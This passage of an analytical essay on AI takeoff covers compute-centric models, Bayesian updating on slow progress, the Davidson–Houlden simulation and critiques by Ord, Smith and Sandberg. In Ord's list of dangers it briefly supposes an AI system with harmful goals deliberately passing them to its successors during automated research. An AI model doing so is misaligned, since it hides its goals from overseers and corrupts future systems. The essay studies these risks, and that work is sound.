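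Later models of AI takeoff suggest the opposite. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes Tom Davidson's economy-wide model. Davidson defines takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of all cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. His median estimate is that training AI that can do every task would take 10^36 calculations with 2020 algorithms. If he lowers this to 10^31, which would bring such AI sooner, takeoff becomes significantly faster, with about a 40% chance of lasting less than a year and a 70% chance of lasting less than three.

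Outside inputs may also be growing more slowly by the time of a late takeoff, as the AI Futures Project expects. A company that crosses the threshold in 2040 might have many more chips than one that crosses in 2028, but add to them more slowly. The larger stock makes progress faster at the start, while the slower growth adds less to the feedback loop afterwards.

A large stock of chips could also raise the limit on software progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents evidence that some new algorithms show their full benefit only at large scale, so a company with more chips may have more improvements left to find. The article also cites DeepSeek-V3 as an example of how much algorithms can do with limited hardware. The Chinese model's final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's largest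 Llama 3.1 model.

Whether a long phase uses up the room for better software therefore depends on how much of its progress comes from software rather than chips. Forethought estimates this room by comparing the calculations used to train an AI system with the 10^24 used in human learning. Suppose that two companies each build a system that can match human researchers, and that the systems are equally expensive to run. One company trains its system with 10^28 calculations, and the other, which has worse algorithms but more chips, uses 10^30. By Forethought's method, the second company has a hundred times as much room left for better software. A long phase driven mostly by more chips could thus end in a larger explosion than a short one driven mostly by better software.

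### What four slow doublings show

The chance of a crossing should fall as doublings go by without one, but how much it falls depends on our initial expectations. As a made-up example, suppose we give a 30% chance that the loop crosses p = 1 within the next four doublings of software efficiency, a 30% chance that it crosses later, and a 40% chance that it never does. The chance that it ever crosses is then 60%.

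If p is still below 1 after four doublings, an early crossing is ruled out. The other two possibilities had a combined probability of 70%, and a late crossing accounted for 30%, so the chance that the loop will ever cross is now 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%. In general, if a is the prior probability of an early crossing and b that of a late one, the probability of a crossing once the early period has passed without one is b / (1 − a).

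| Crosses within four doublings | Crosses later | Never crosses | Chance of ever crossing, before | After four doublings without a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 43% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 56% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 90% | 86% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 20% | 11% |

A long phase should make someone who expected an early crossing or none at all much more sceptical of an explosion, but someone who always expected a late crossing learns very little from it. Both start at 60% (second and third rows), so we can't tell from someone's overall probability of an explosion alone how they should respond to a long phase.

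The chance of a crossing soon may hardly change. In the first row, suppose 20 of the 30 percentage points for a late crossing fall in the next four doublings. The chance of a crossing during those doublings is then 0.2 / 0.7, or 29%, almost the same as the 30% we gave the first four.

A rising p can outweigh the delay. Suppose measurements show p climbing from 0.6 to 0.8 over the four doublings, and this is three times as likely in a loop that will eventually cross as in one that never will. The odds of crossing then rise from 3:4 to 9:4, or from a probability of 43% to 69%, which is higher than before the four doublings. If p stays at 0.6, the probability should instead fall below 43%. We can't tell which is happening from the growth rate alone, because growth slows in both kinds of loop when outside inputs are fixed.

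Doublings are a better unit than years for this purpose, because if a company stops training for a year, the crossing comes later but we learn nothing about whether the loop can accelerate. The AI Futures Project expects that another year of data will usually narrow its forecast for automated coding, but the forecast may become less certain if the data point to a later date, because the remaining probability is spread over more years.

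None of these probabilities concerns the speed of progress after a crossing. To answer the question about a rapid explosion, we also have to say how likely it is that an early or a late crossing would lead to one. With the priors in the first row:

| Chance that an early crossing leads to a rapid explosion | Chance that a late crossing does | Overall chance before | Overall chance after four doublings |
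|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 21% | 9% |
| 35% | 35% | 21% | 15% |
| 20% | 50% | 21% | 21% |

If shrinking room matters most, as in the first row, a long phase cuts the chance of a rapid explosion by more than half. If accumulated chips matter most, as in the last row, a long phase makes a crossing less likely but progress afterwards faster, and these effects cancel out. For present AI systems, the first or second row seems more plausible than the last, because companies already use their chips for AI research as they buy them. The last row would be more plausible if a missing idea could make those chips far more productive.

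### How fast might progress become?

Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which starts from fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips, is the most detailed attempt to estimate the speed of a software intelligence explosion. Forethought describes three key inputs:

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster software progress becomes at the moment of automation | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
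| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 to 16 | 11 |

The first input comes partly from a survey of five AI researchers, who considered the 900-fold increase in research labour that the simulation starts with. They estimated that it would speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5, which implies about 10 times for software alone. Their answers about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems might already have made the easiest improvements.

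They drew the inputs at random many times and counted how much progress fitted into the fastest year:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round the one-year results to about 60% and 20%, though they write that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". They still consider the broad result meaningful: progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now, and could be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

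A slowing loop can pass the three-year mark because of the initial jump alone, so the 60% is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. The simulation attributes half of recent progress to software and half to computing, so three years of overall progress correspond to six years of software progress. Software doubled every three months at the recent pace, counted in equivalent numbers of AI researchers, so six years is 24 doublings. With the median speed-up of 8 times, the first doubling takes about 11 days. If r stayed at 0.9, each doubling would take about 2% longer than the last, and all 24 would take 11.9 months. The ten-year mark is harder to reach this way, and Davidson and Houlden say it requires both distant limits and returns that stay high until software gets close to those limits.

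A longer sub-exponential phase would probably change all three inputs. More chips would allow more AI researchers at the moment of automation, but earlier AI systems would already have sped up research, so the jump might be smaller. The returns would be lower and the limits closer if software had improved a lot in the meantime. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years before automation is complete. The chance of three years of progress in one year was 59%, about the same as before, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%.

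If the inputs stay the same, a gradual start makes the explosion slower. The gradual version produces a larger explosion, but it also starts from more favourable inputs. Its median r is 1.7 instead of 1.2, and it places the limits three years further away, because it begins earlier, when software is less advanced. Davidson and Houlden think these changes presumably explain the difference.

The simulation also assumes that AI improves along smooth trends, so it leaves out radically new approaches and sudden halts. It treats capability as one number and doesn't describe how AI systems would find improvements or produce the training data they need. It assumes that software improvements keep raising capability at the historical rate, although creating good data might take a lot of computing. Fixing the number of chips probably makes the estimate too low, since companies would keep buying more.

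Readers criticised the paper online for understating how crude its estimates are. One objected that a long report with growth equations and thousands of random draws suggests more evidence than there is, especially about the limits of software. He saw no reason why a better learning algorithm should be 3 to 30 times better than the brain's rather than 300 or 3 million times. Davidson replied that the model is only a few lines of code and that the report is long because it estimates the inputs in several ways. He agreed that the estimate of the limits was especially speculative and that a wider range would be reasonable. When Davidson raised the highest possible advantage over human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed.

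The criticism therefore matters most for the extreme outcomes. The estimate for three years of progress depends much more on the initial speed-up, and the evidence for that is also mostly guesses. All the percentages assume that full automation has already happened and that nobody pauses to check the new systems, so the chance of such a year as seen from today must be lower.

### Danger without an explosion

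AI progress can become dangerously fast without accelerating by itself. Suppose capability would follow A(t) with human researchers alone. Under Ord's constant tenfold speed-up, it follows A(10t) instead, so each year brings ten years of progress at the human-only pace, even if the curve is sub-exponential.

Ord gives several reasons why such speed could be dangerous. AI capabilities might advance faster than safety research, careful decisions inside companies, and society's ability to respond. Each new model could be so much more capable than the last that nobody can learn from the harm a moderately powerful one causes. The leading company could also pull far ahead of its rivals, because at ten times the earlier pace, a three-month lead equals 30 months of earlier progress. And if a single AI system with harmful goals took part in the research, it could deliberately pass them on to all its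 successors.

Kwa's model may be an example, since its research output rises hugely but never begins a self-sustaining acceleration. Anyone watching only for such an acceleration would miss the rise.

Noah Smith, writing in Noahpinion in November 2026, doubts that an explosion is what people should be debating. He argues that if AI can start an explosion at some level of capability, it will reach that level. Halving the pace of progress might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks governments could slow AI down if they were frightened enough, but couldn't stop it, and that safety research would fall behind as soon as an explosion began.

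Second, he doubts whether an explosion would be more dangerous than steady progress, or even distinguishable from it. He says that in about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated all human mathematicians, and nobody calls that an explosion. He adds that steady technical progress can have sudden economic effects. Companies tend to adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, so productivity in each area rises quickly and then levels off, as it did with electrification.

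Smith's second doubt is more convincing than his first. In the first, he assumes that the threshold exists and that nothing will stop AI from reaching it, but a shortage of chips or of easy discoveries could keep the loop below p = 1 permanently. He also treats a delay of two to five years as a small gain, though that is long enough to train several generations of models and learn from their failures, at least while progress is still steady. Smith accepts that slowing down might help safety research if progress is steady.

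The risk of a rapid explosion also depends on what is slowed. If rules hold back AI research but companies keep buying chips, a later breakthrough could have more hardware to run on, as in Sandberg's argument. A limit on chips would avoid this buildup of hardware. Sandberg mentions deliberately slowing hardware improvement as a possible precaution, but doubts that anyone would want to do it.

Governments could also be less prepared for a late explosion than for an early one, even though they had more time. Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress could outpace society's capacity to prepare and adapt. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg describes how this could happen after a long period of disappointing results. Few people would expect a breakthrough, so there would be little incentive to maintain expensive protections against one. When it came, developers would be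 tempted to neglect safety to gain the advantage of being first. This argument is weaker if AI keeps improving quickly throughout the long phase, because governments would then have reason to maintain many of the same protections whether or not they expected an explosion.
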